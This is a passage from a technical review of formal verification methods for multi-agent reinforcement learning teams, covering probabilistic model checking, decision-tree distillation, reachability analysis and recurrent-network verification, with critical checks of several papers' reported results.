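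When all agents act at every step, the wrapper must query every network and combine the outputs into one joint action. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, used model checking to verify cooperative teams with and without an attacker, and found that their approach scaled better than checking the full model. More recently, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) turned to testing such teams in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method runs the team from starting states in which the agents' own estimates of future reward disagree, which can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. They note that the joint state and action spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents.

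### Policies that choose at random

Many trained networks output a probability for each action, and the agent's action is then sampled from those probabilities. The turn-based method replaces such a policy with one that always takes the most likely action, which can hide failures. Suppose the floor is no longer slippery, A always goes first, and B waits with probability 0.98 but enters with probability 0.02. The most likely joint action is (forward, wait), so the simplified team never collides, although the real team collides on 2% of its first attempts.

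*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) removes this simplification for single agents. Its program follows every action that the policy has a nonzero probability of choosing and weights the action's outcomes by that probability, as in the formula for the induced chain. The paper compares the two approaches on small versions of video games and on a grid with moving obstacles.

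| Query | Most likely actions only | Actual random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut changed the probability of a collision from 1.0 to 0. The 1.0 does not mean that the climber is reckless, because the query has no deadline. If every step carries even a tiny risk, a long enough run almost surely ends in a collision. A query with a step limit would be more informative.

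Gross and Spieker also checked the full models, which gave 1.0 for every query. This is a bound over all possible policies: some policy always gets the chicken across, but the trained one succeeds only 70% of the time. The full checks took two seconds or less, while the checks of the random policies took up to 22 minutes. Nearly all of that time went into building the chain rather than solving the equations.

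The random policies also reached as many states as the full models contain. When a network gives every action some probability, however small, the program has to follow all of them, so building only the reachable part no longer makes the model smaller. The number of joint actions also multiplies with each robot added to a team. For five robots with three actions each, the program has to follow 243 joint actions in every state, compared with one for a deterministic team.

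### What the model has to contain

All of these calculations need a finite model with known probabilities. Gross's tools read the model from a file written in PRISM, a modelling language, so if a team was trained in an ordinary simulator, someone must also describe its environment in PRISM. The result applies to that description, so if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the real team does worse than 0.9681.

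Small errors in the model can greatly change the computed probability. In the board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning then ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, and they note that this variation has a much larger influence than the players' strategy.

The doorway verdict is fragile in the same way. Suppose an engineer knows each collision probability only to within 0.01, and any change in it is offset by an opposite change in the probability of crossing. In the worst case, the collision probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, and the team succeeds with probability 0.947. In the best case, they are 0.01 and 0, and the team succeeds with probability 0.989. A threshold of 0.95 lies between the two, so the verdict is "unknown" until someone measures the collision probabilities more precisely.

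The turn-based method also assumes that every agent observes the full state, but this assumption is easier to remove. *COOL-MC* (2026), a later paper that applies the tool to bridge maintenance, defines the chain for a policy that receives only an observation of the state. The program computes that observation from the full state and passes it to the network. For a team, it could do this separately for each agent, and the chain would then include any mistakes B makes because it cannot see the plate.

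This works only if the policies have no memory. If a network stores information about earlier observations, its hidden state becomes part of the chain's state, which causes the difficulties described at the start. Continuous positions and actions must also be made discrete before any of these tools can list them.

### Asking whether a team ever follows a given order

Users of a trained team often have a looser question than "with what probability?". They may want to know why the robots never do things in the order they expected. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, give the example of a user who asks why two robots don't clear an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. Their program turns the order into a formula of the form

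P>0[F(*task 1* ∧ F(*task 2* ∧ …))],

where each task label also names the agents that complete it. The formula is in PCTL\*, an extension of PCTL that allows nested temporal conditions inside the probability bound. It holds if the team has any chance at all of following that order, so a "yes" may describe something that happens once in a million runs. It also has no avoidance condition. The paper leaves "sequencing with avoidance" to future work, so in the doorway it could ask whether a crossing ever follows a press, but not whether the robots stay out of the doorway until then.

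Boggess and colleagues apply the model checker to an abstract model built from sampled runs, rather than to the exact chain. They run the team and record only which agents have completed which tasks. Each combination becomes one abstract state, and the program counts how often the team moves from one to another. This keeps the models small, with 132 states for nine agents and five tasks in a world where some agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates. The program confirmed a possible task order in 1.4 seconds. An impossible one took 127 seconds, because the program then samples more runs from promising states and generates an explanation, such as "Robot I needs Robot III to help rescue the victim".

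The small model weakens both answers. A "no" means that no sampled behaviour fits the order, and Boggess and colleagues claim only that this answer is correct with high probability. In the experiments, the extra search was ten runs of at most 50 steps.

They do claim that a "yes" is always correct. They argue that because every step in the abstract model comes from at least one sampled step of the real team, some real run must follow the whole path. But the steps may come from different runs, so this conclusion is not justified. Suppose the team sometimes completes tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order and then stops, and at other times completes 2, 1, 3 and then 4. Both kinds of run reach the abstract state "1, 2 and 3 complete", though the robots may be standing in different places. The abstract model therefore contains the path 1, 2, 3, 4, which the team never follows. A recorded run showing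 the order would confirm that the team can follow it.

The explanations still helped people judge whether a new plan was possible. In a study with 88 participants, the explanations led to 3.1 correct answers out of 4, compared with 0.6 for an adapted single-agent method.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), the same researchers dropped the model checker and considered agents that act on local observations without a shared clock. For each episode, their program diagrams which tasks came before which, using only the order in which each agent completed its own tasks and the tasks that agents completed together. It then answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next, using "may" where the order is uncertain. It handled up to nine agents in some settings and 19 tasks in another.

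The program's explanations can be too uncertain to give an answer. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanations were uncertain. In the doorway example, A presses the plate and B crosses, and neither robot records the other's task. Unless a shared task links the two, the diagram doesn't show which happens first, and the staged requirement depends on that order.

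## Replacing the networks with decision trees

When several agents move at once, the number of joint states quickly becomes too large for an exact check. One response is to approximate the policy networks with decision trees and check those instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the nearest robot within two cells?", that ends in an action. A process called distillation fits a tree to a record of what a network did in many situations. The tree's tests can then be written directly into a model checker's input file.

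Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network policy. It runs the current tree, looks up the action the network would take in each state the tree reached, adds those actions to the training data and fits a new tree. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight. For a simplified game of Pong, they then checked whether the tree could ever lose. They found a case in which it did and fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer. Because the tree itself plays the game, the proof that it cannot lose covers the policy in use.

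*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams, where fitting each agent's tree separately can lose the agents' coordination. In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets, but defenders with separately fitted trees mostly attended to the same one. MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do. Its defenders succeeded in 77% of games against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for trees fitted separately with VIPER's weighting and 24% for trees fitted simply to copy the networks' behaviour. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) coordinates the trees with less computation by fitting them separately to shared examples that emphasise moments when the team's joint action matters.

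Farooq and Iqbal use trees for a different purpose in their study of drone teams. They fit plain decision-tree copies of the networks, verify the copies, and argue that the results carry over to the networks. VIPER doesn't need that argument, which is the source of most of the difficulties described below.

### From network to model checker

Three, five or seven drones search for three stationary targets on the 20-by-20 grid. A drone senses targets within two cells and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells.

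The networks receive 14 numbers describing a drone's position, velocity and surroundings. Trees fitted to those numbers chose the same action as the network only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore compute 50 features, including distances, message codes and the time remaining. With these, agreement on held-out examples rose to 97.9% for five drones, and was 98.2% for three and 96.8% for seven. Each tree for the five-drone team has about 1,800 tests, which is too many for a person to read in full, but a program can translate it.

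The translation produces a file in the modelling language of the PRISM model checker. Every test must use whole numbers that the model can compute, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The trees are deterministic, but the model adds random errors. If a branch of the tree predicted the network's action correctly in 94% of held-out examples, the modelled drone takes the predicted action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random.

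The model checker then examines the drones in pairs. This pairing, rather than the trees, keeps the models small, at about 160,000 reachable states each. The two drones in a pair follow their trees, while the others move at random with probabilities estimated from 1,000 separate runs. Adding up the pairs' collision probabilities gives a figure for the team.

The method works best when the drones' messages are discrete. Farooq and Iqbal also tried two kinds of team, TarMAC and CommNet, whose messages are lists of real numbers. PRISM needs a finite set of messages, so they grouped the messages into 128 clusters. Agreement fell to 86.3% and 84.7%, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes, although the teams performed the task about equally well.

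### Results for the trees and the networks

The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It failed to capture every target within 200 steps and to divide into distinct roles (68.8% against a required 75%). The count of 16 is generous because it includes the three-target property, which seems to describe the same event as the failed capture property, and property C3, which requires almost nothing as written. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

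To test whether the results carry over, Farooq and Iqbal simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks and compared six properties.

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
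| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |

The networks did slightly better than the trees in every row, so the trees' results were conservative here. The paper describes the safety gaps as within the 95% confidence intervals, but all six gaps are larger than the margins of error printed beside them. The differences are therefore probably real, though the safety differences are small. The simulation left out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying connected.

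Simulation is better evidence than the decision trees that the networks meet the collision limit. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of simulated episodes, well below the 1% limit, and this result doesn't depend on how accurately the trees copy the networks. The trees would be useful here if they supported a claim that simulation could not, such as a proven bound.

The last row is in doubt because the paper also reports that the networks succeed at the task in 73.8% of episodes. If success means capturing all three targets, as it does in the reward, this figure conflicts with the 48.2%, and using it would widen the gap between trees and networks from 4.4 points to 30.

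The 1% limit has a weak basis. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to a US aviation circular that they say specifies less than a 1% probability of losing separation. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such number and gives pilots non-binding advice on watching for other aircraft. The drones would also exceed the limit, since the tree model loses separation in 2.8% of episodes.

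### Why reaching transfers less well than avoiding

A wrong move usually wastes time, and it causes a collision only if another robot is close. In the slippery doorway example, suppose a tree for robot A waits on 10% of the steps on which the network would go forward. Nothing happens when both robots wait. But if a different faulty tree makes robot B go forward on 10% of the steps on which it should wait for A, the robots collide.

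| Team | Crashes eventually | Exchanges rooms within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 3.2% | 95.8% |
| A sometimes hesitates | 3.2% | 93.3% |
| B sometimes goes too early | 13.6% | 85.6% |

Both copies make the same share of errors in the starting state. Hesitation makes the team late but doesn't change the crash probability. Avoidance transfers well in this case because the errors are harmless, but badly when they occur at the wrong moment.

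The drones' errors seem to be mostly harmless. According to Farooq and Iqbal, 68% of the disagreements occur where a drone has at least three neighbours within message range, and only 7% where another drone is within two cells. Still, at 2.1% disagreement, a drone's tree and network differ on about 4.2 steps of a full 200-step episode. With five drones, that makes about 1.5 disagreements per episode within two cells of another drone, most of which evidently don't lead to a crash.

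A reaching property can transfer as well as separation does. The gap for "at least one target captured" is 0.6 points, the same as for separation. Two hundred steps leave plenty of time to reach one target even after a wrong turn. Capturing all three takes many more correct decisions, and about half the episodes run out of time, so a small delay can more easily change the outcome.

The agreement rate does not measure how much a tree's errors reduce its reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which one copy of the network disagrees with it on a shrinking share of steps as runs get longer but earns no reward, while another disagrees on a large share of steps and earns almost the full reward. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. The drone trees are fitted only by counting disagreements, so an error in open space counts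 as much as one beside another drone.

### What the transfer bound proves

Farooq and Iqbal also give a general bound. Start the tree and the network in the same state, with the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first step on which they choose different actions, so the network can collide where the tree does not only if they disagree at some point. The chance of any disagreement is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If ε is the disagreement rate and H the number of steps, then

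P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H · ε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as the paper acknowledges. The bound also covers only one drone. Because the 2.1% is measured for each drone separately, the added term for a team of five is 21.

Making the trees accurate enough would be difficult. With the trees at 0.3%, proving a bound of 1% would require the added term to be at most 0.007. That allows one disagreement with the networks in about 29,000 steps for a single drone, or one in about 143,000 for each drone in a team of five. The deepest trees in the study, with up to 20 tests in a row, still disagreed on 1.7% of steps.

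A high agreement rate on sampled data also doesn't show that the tree matches the network on other inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes this point about language models. A simple program that matched a network on a dataset could still fail a formal equivalence check, for instance by choosing a double quotation mark where the network chose a single one.

The bound also compares the network with the tree, but the 0.3% comes from a PRISM model that differs from both, partly because its errors are random. Suppose a branch of the tree covers ten equally common situations and the network departs from it in one of them. The model gives each situation a 10% chance of some other action, whereas the real drone always departs in that one situation and never in the rest. If the team keeps returning to that situation, it could do much worse than the model. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim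 that their error model is conservative, but they show that removing the random errors changes the collision figure only from 0.3% to 0.25%.

### Estimating the other drones

The larger gap concerns the drones outside each pair. Their messages and positions influence the pair, so a wrong model of them can make the pair's collision probability wrong. The estimates depend only on a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them. With 16 regions, four neighbour levels and three distance ranges, there should be 192 contexts. The paper reports 48, of which the runs visited 44, or 92%. If the true number is 192, the runs visited less than a quarter of them.

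Some checks are reassuring. For three drones, the full joint model is small enough to solve, and it gives a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding the pairwise probabilities. Halving the data used for the estimates changed the collision probability by only 0.08 percentage points.

The paper then computes a worst case by allowing this 0.08-point error in each of the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. The errors sum to 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, and adding the 0.41% already computed gives 2.09%. This is more than double the limit, although the paper says the total is "well below the 1% safety threshold". Even five drones, which form ten pairs, would exceed the limit, with 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%.

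The 0.08 is the change in the team's total after one experiment with less data, not a proven error for a pair, so this calculation doesn't show that the drones are unsafe. Multiplying 0.08 by 21 probably overstates the effect of having less data, but the experiment doesn't rule out a larger error from another cause, such as contexts that are too coarse, so the calculation gives no worst case in either direction.

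### Why adding pairs works only for some properties

A team has a collision exactly when at least one pair of agents collides, so the team's collision probability is at most the sum of the pair probabilities. This rule, the union bound, holds however strongly the collisions depend on one another. If the pair probabilities are correct, any error in the sum overstates the risk, which is the safe direction for a limit on accidents.

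For a joint task, however, the sum of the pair probabilities does not indicate how often the whole team succeeds. Suppose three drones each capture one of the three targets on every run. The team always succeeds, but no pair ever captures all three targets, so the pair probabilities add up to zero. If every drone instead had to visit every target, a pair might finish in time while the third drone was still on its way. The pair probabilities could then be high even though the team always failed.

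For capture, Farooq and Iqbal therefore check reaching properties for individual drones instead of adding up pairs, using the estimated models for the rest of the team. No inequality then guarantees that the result is conservative. The computed probability of capture would be too high if the models made the other drones slightly too efficient, and too low if they made them too slow. Cooperation properties use all the drones within message range, but Farooq and Iqbal note that information relayed over more than two links may still be missing.

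Staying connected is also a property of the whole team, since it depends on a chain of drones, each within message range of the next. It is one of the safety properties that the simulation did not test.

### Towards a real bound

Farooq and Iqbal's first proposed remedy is to replace each estimated probability with an interval. The model checker then looks for the worst values inside the intervals. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* gives the queries Pmin and Pmax for the lowest and highest probability of reaching a state. The study used PRISM 4.7, but interval models were added in version 4.8. The paper puts the resulting collision bound at about 0.8%, with two to three times the running time.

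That figure looks optimistic. It depends on 99% confidence intervals being between 0.03 and 0.05 wide, but half the visited contexts have 87 samples or fewer. With 87 samples, such an interval is about 0.06 wide even if every sample gives the same result, and wider otherwise.

An interval from sampled runs also covers only a drone's average behaviour in a context. A drone that turns towards its neighbour on 3% of visits to a context might do so every time in one particular cell. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem for a single agent. They group similar states and use the network's weights to calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action anywhere in the group. They then prove that the resulting worst case is an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Because they analyse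 the network itself, they don't have to show that results from a copy also hold for it.

The second proposal is to use contracts between agents, such as "a drone within three cells of another sends an avoid message with probability at least 0.9". A pair's model could use these contracts instead of estimated behaviour, provided someone proves that the networks satisfy them.

Controlling the drones with the trees instead of the networks, as in VIPER, would remove the disagreement between the trees and the networks, though each pair's model would still only estimate the other drones. This may not be possible with these trees, because their most common test is on the distance to the nearest target, and a drone that senses targets only within two cells often won't know that distance.

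## Checking the networks on every possible run

Engineers often know how large a sensor error or a gust of wind can be, but not how likely it is. The formula then has to hold on every run the model allows. The methods in this section work on whole regions of states instead of listing states one by one, so positions can stay continuous.

### Pushing a set of states forward

Forward reachability analysis starts from the set of all possible initial states. The networks turn the observations from those states into a set of actions, and the model of the environment turns the states and actions into the set of all possible next states. Repeating this gives one set per time step. For a team, each state contains the positions of all the agents.

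If none of the sets through step T touches the unsafe region, no run enters it in the first T steps. If one of the sets lies wholly inside the goal, every run is in the goal at that step. Proving an until formula such as ¬*crash* U *done* requires the sets to avoid the unsafe region only until one of them lies wholly inside the goal.

The goal test can fail for a team that always succeeds. Suppose robots that start close to their goal are inside it only at step 4, while robots that start further back are inside it only at step 5. Every run reaches the goal, but there is no step at which the whole set of possible positions lies inside it. Splitting the starting region in two and checking each half separately solves the problem.

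*Verse* (2026) applies forward analysis to scenarios with several cars or drones, some controlled by a neural network. One requirement is that the vehicles always stay at least 1 m apart. In another scenario, a drone moves downward to avoid a collision and enters an unsafe region, so a check for collisions alone would have missed the failure.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the usual ways of breaking a large system into parts don't extend to teams in general, because team requirements depend on the joint state. Formal verification has therefore worked only on small teams, or on large ones with a special structure, such as vehicles that plan their paths one after another.

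### How "unknown" arises

The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. The simplest is a box, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

Suppose robot A waits to the left of the doorway, somewhere between the 0 m and 1 m marks. Robot B approaches from the right, and its network always stops it exactly 1 m from A. The robots must stay at least 0.5 m apart.

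| A's position | B's position | Smallest gap in the box | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 1 to 2 m | 0 m | unknown |
| 0 to 0.5 m | 1 to 1.5 m | 0.5 m | holds |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 1.5 to 2 m | 0.5 m | holds |

The true gap between the robots is always one metre. But the first box stores the range of each robot's position and not how the two positions are related, so it includes the case where both robots are at the 1 m mark, which no run produces. Cutting A's range in half and checking each half separately proves the property, since the two halves together cover every case.

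Well-coordinated agents stay apart by adjusting to one another, but a box bounds each coordinate separately and so loses the relationship between their positions. Splitting the box recovers some of this information but leaves more boxes to check. Four robots on a flat floor have eight coordinates, and halving the range of each one gives 2⁸ = 256 boxes.

The errors also build up over time because each box is computed from the one before. Manganaris and colleagues report that these errors were often large in early tools, which bounded the network's behaviour and passed the result to a separate program for the physics.

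*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* gives an example of an "unknown" verdict. A simulated wheeled vehicle had to reach a goal past two obstacles, starting from a slightly uncertain position. With one simple policy, all the sampled runs missed the obstacles, but the computed boxes overlapped one. The paper also compares two policies that drove almost identically, one of which had much tighter boxes because its training put more weight on keeping them small. An "unknown" verdict can therefore depend on how a network was trained, even when its behaviour is nearly the same.

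### Working backwards from the goal

A verifier can also work backward from the goal or the unsafe region to find which earlier states lead there. Because the environment is uncertain, this question has two answers. Suppose a robot moves forward 0.8 to 1.2 m per step, and the target region lies between the 5 m and 6 m marks.

- From 4.2 m to 4.8 m, the robot *must* be in the region after one step, whatever happens.
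- From 3.8 m to 5.2 m, it *may* be in the region after one step.

The verifier checks that every starting state is in the "must" set if the region is the goal, and that no starting state is in the "may" set if the region is an obstacle. An approximate "must" set has to err on the small side, because one that is too large would include states from which the robot can miss the goal. An approximate "may" set has to err on the large side, because one that is too small would leave out states from which the robot can hit the obstacle.

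*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. FABRIC divides the time horizon into F forward steps from the start and B backward steps from the goal and the unsafe region. The reach property holds if the forward set at step F lies inside the goal's "must" set. The avoid property holds if no forward set intersects the unsafe region and the set at step F also intersects none of the region's "may" sets.

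If the robot in the example starts between 3.45 m and 3.55 m, one forward step takes it to somewhere between 4.25 m and 4.75 m. That range lies inside the "must" set, so the robot is certain to be in the goal after two steps.

Computing sets backwards through a neural network is harder than computing them forwards. FABRIC encloses a "may" set by using an optimiser to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the system could enter the region. These values define a box, and repeating the calculation inside it often shrinks it further. For a "must" set, the most successful variant samples states from the enclosing box and keeps those that certainly reach the goal. It then fits a smaller box among them and tests this box with a forward check. If the check fails, the method tries a smaller box.

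The combination saves time only on some problems. The table shows the largest networks that Akinwande and colleagues tested. Each FABRIC time is the total for its separate reaching and avoiding checks.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 26 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

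For the car, replacing the last three of fifty forward steps cut the time by almost three-quarters. For the aircraft, the avoid check alone was faster than forward analysis, but the reach check was slower.

FABRIC was built for single systems, each with one memoryless network. Two of the cars could in principle be treated as one system with eight state variables, four for each car, but the largest system tested had six. FABRIC uses the reach-always-avoid version of the requirement, limited to the time horizon.

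### Several agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for verifying teams of agents. Each agent has its own observations and its own network, which may be recurrent. The environment responds to the agents' joint action with a set of possible next states. The system's full state consists of the environment's state and every agent's hidden state, so the method tracks which hidden states can occur together.

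The specification can be any LTL formula whose atomic propositions are linear inequalities over the environment's state, such as "A is at least 0.5 m to the left of B". The networks and the environment must be piecewise linear, meaning they consist of straight-line pieces. Networks built from the common function max(0, x) qualify. The experiments replace the curved functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so their results apply to the approximated physics.

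For a formula with a time limit, the method unrolls the system by writing out one copy of the networks and environment for each step. "*Done* within three steps" becomes "*done* at step 1, or at step 2, or at step 3". The method first tries to check whether the formula holds by passing bounds through the copies, which is fast but can return "unknown".

The paper illustrates this with a tiny recurrent network whose memory z starts at zero. At each step, the network reads two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

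y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), new z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z).

The requirement is that z is at most 2 after three steps. It holds because y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs and y₁ can never exceed y₂, so z stays at zero. Bounding y₁ and y₂ separately ignores this relationship. Since y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, the upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step, giving 1, 2 and 3, and the third exceeds the limit.

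When the bounds are inconclusive, the method uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is exact. Each max(0, x) becomes a few linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable that records whether x is positive. A solver then searches for a run that violates the formula. In the worst case, each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, but the bounds from the first stage can remove some of these variables. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no yes-or-no variable.

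Hosseini and colleagues compared running times on a single simulated lunar lander. For a five-step question, an earlier tool took more than two hours, exact constraints alone took about 80 seconds, and the combined method took about 50. At ten steps, the earlier tool timed out, and the combined method was about four times faster than exact constraints alone. The paper describes this last speedup as around an order of magnitude, which is more than its timings show.

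Every formula with time limits is decidable in this setting: given enough time, an algorithm can always determine whether it holds. Such a formula is a finite combination of linear inequalities at fixed steps, so the solver can search for a run that violates it. A single query has to cover the whole combination, because separate checks of whether every run is in the goal at step 4 and whether every run is there at step 5 would fail on the robots that arrive at different times.

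Without time limits, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case correctly. Hosseini and colleagues prove this for a single agent in a fully visible environment. A recurrent network can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that decided every "eventually" formula could also decide whether any program ever halts, which is impossible.

### Loops and invariants

Unrolling can still settle some formulas that have no time limit. If every run reaches the goal within ten steps, "eventually *done*" is true, and if some run crashes at step 7, "always no crash" is false. Showing that "eventually *done*" is false or that "always no crash" is true requires other kinds of evidence.

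| Formula | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*crash* | an invariant with no crash states | a run that crashes within k steps |
| F *done* | every run reaches *done* within k steps | a loop that never reaches *done*, or an invariant with no *done* states |
| ¬*crash* U *done* | every run reaches *done* safely within k steps | a run that crashes first, or either kind of evidence against F *done* |

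A loop is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The environment can then make the same choices again, so the run can repeat forever. The hidden states must repeat as well as the positions. If both robots wait at the doorway while a counter in A's memory keeps rising, the positions repeat but the state does not, and A might go once the counter reaches ten.

The algorithm printed in the paper for finding loops can report one that doesn't exist. It computes the set of states without *done* at each step and reports a loop when two of these sets overlap. But two different runs may pass through the same state at different steps without either one looping. For example, a robot might start anywhere between 0 m and 2 m and drive one metre per step towards a goal that begins at 10 m. After one step it is between 1 m and 3 m, so the two sets overlap between 1 m and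 2 m. The algorithm would report that the robot can fail to reach its goal, although it arrives within ten steps on every run.

Requiring a single run to have the same state at both steps fixes this. The paper uses loop search on a pendulum that starts from an uncertain position, so any refutation found there needs this stricter check. The search also has to use exact constraints, because a loose enclosure can contain states that never occur.

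An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no run can leave. If all its states are safe, the system is safe forever. Suppose the doorway team always sends A first and then B, and both stay once they have crossed. Then the states (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (R,D) and (R,L) form an invariant, because each leads only to itself or to the next one. None of them is a crash.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One collects the reachable states step by step until a step adds nothing new. The other starts with every conceivable state and repeatedly computes the set of next states until only safe states remain. Both can use loose bounds, because an invariant larger than necessary still proves safety if it contains no unsafe state.

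In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, the method proved in under 12 seconds that one recurrent network keeps the pole within each of four tilt limits forever. For a second network, it proved the tightest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds but timed out at π/30 and π/10. Those looser limits needed no separate proof, since a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within them.

An invariant can prove that a vehicle stays within a region, but that region may be larger than the goal. In the paper on relaxed verification, the box at step 23 lies inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step 22 box. That box is about 5.5 units long, while the goal is one unit long. The result proves that the vehicle avoids the obstacles from then on, but not that it settles in its goal.

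A program has to compute invariants of this kind as sets. The certificate functions in the next section, such as barrier and Lyapunov functions, instead describe these regions with a formula or a network.

### The test with two and four agents

Hosseini and colleagues' multi-agent experiment uses Simple Spread, a simulation in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. They checked teams of two and four. Each agent had a small recurrent network with two layers of eight units and could start anywhere in the arena. Let *p* mean that agent 1 is within 0.1 of some landmark. The two formulas were

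- stability, F≤t G≤t *p*: agent 1 reaches a landmark and stays at one;
- recurrence, G≤t F≤t *p*: agent 1 keeps returning to a landmark.

The time limit t ranged from 0 to 9. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases, and the running time of the exact method grew almost exponentially with t. Each formula nests one time limit inside another, so t = 9 covers up to 18 steps, while the drone episodes in Farooq and Iqbal's study last up to 200 steps.

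The paper reports that stability holds and recurrence fails, which is impossible. Its definitions count the steps within each limit from 1. For t = 3, stability requires agent 1 to be at a landmark throughout steps 2–4, 3–5 or 4–6. Recurrence requires at least one visit in each of these three periods. All three contain step 4, so any run that satisfies stability also satisfies recurrence. The same argument works for every t from 1 to 9.

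The published conference paper and the longer online version both print the verdicts this way round, which makes swapped labels a less likely explanation. A swap would also leave a contradiction at t = 1, where the two formulas have different verdicts even though both mean only that agent 1 is at a landmark at step 2. The running times still give an idea of how much computation the checks need, but the verdicts shouldn't count as evidence about these teams.

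Even if the verdicts were correct, the experiment would test little about teamwork, because both formulas concern only agent 1, and the other agents matter only if they affect what it does. Neither formula covers collisions, although avoiding them is part of the task. The method could handle such a requirement, since it tracks all the agents' positions and memories together. For two agents, the requirement could be G≤9(‖p₁ − p₂‖₁ ≥ 0.3), which keeps the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances between them at 0.3 or more. Four agents would need six such conditions, one for each pair.

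### Estimating which memories lead to bad actions

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give up certainty for speed. Their method, RNN-ProVe, fixes one situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, and estimates what share of the memories the agent could have there would make it choose a bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle.

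During training, RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in which situations. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state can occur in a given situation. It then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the rest lead to the bad action.

Discarding impossible hidden states makes a large difference. In a four-by-four grid world, a single agent chose an action leading to a collision for 23.9% of all random hidden states, but for only 1.4% of those the classifier accepted. A much slower exact calculation also gave 1.4%. In a 16-by-16 grid, the exact calculation did not finish within 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second once the classifier had been trained.

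The percentage is a share of possible hidden states, not of runs. A hidden state that the agent reaches on almost every run can count the same as one it reaches once in a thousand runs. An agent with a score of 1.4% might therefore fail much more or much less often than that in use.

The printed error margins may also be too narrow. The paper's theorem concerns a share of all hidden states, including impossible ones, but the reported percentages are shares of the states the classifier accepted. In the smallest grid, the classifier accepted only about 13% of the samples, so an error can be about eight times larger as a share of the accepted states than as a share of all hidden states.

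For teams, Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and use the worst agent's score for the whole team. They tested two agents that have to push a large box together, where the bad action was failing to push when in front of the box. The score was 1.2% in a 10-by-10 world, with a margin of 1.8 percentage points, and 1.7% in a 20-by-20 world, with a margin of 2.1 points, so both results are compatible with no failures.

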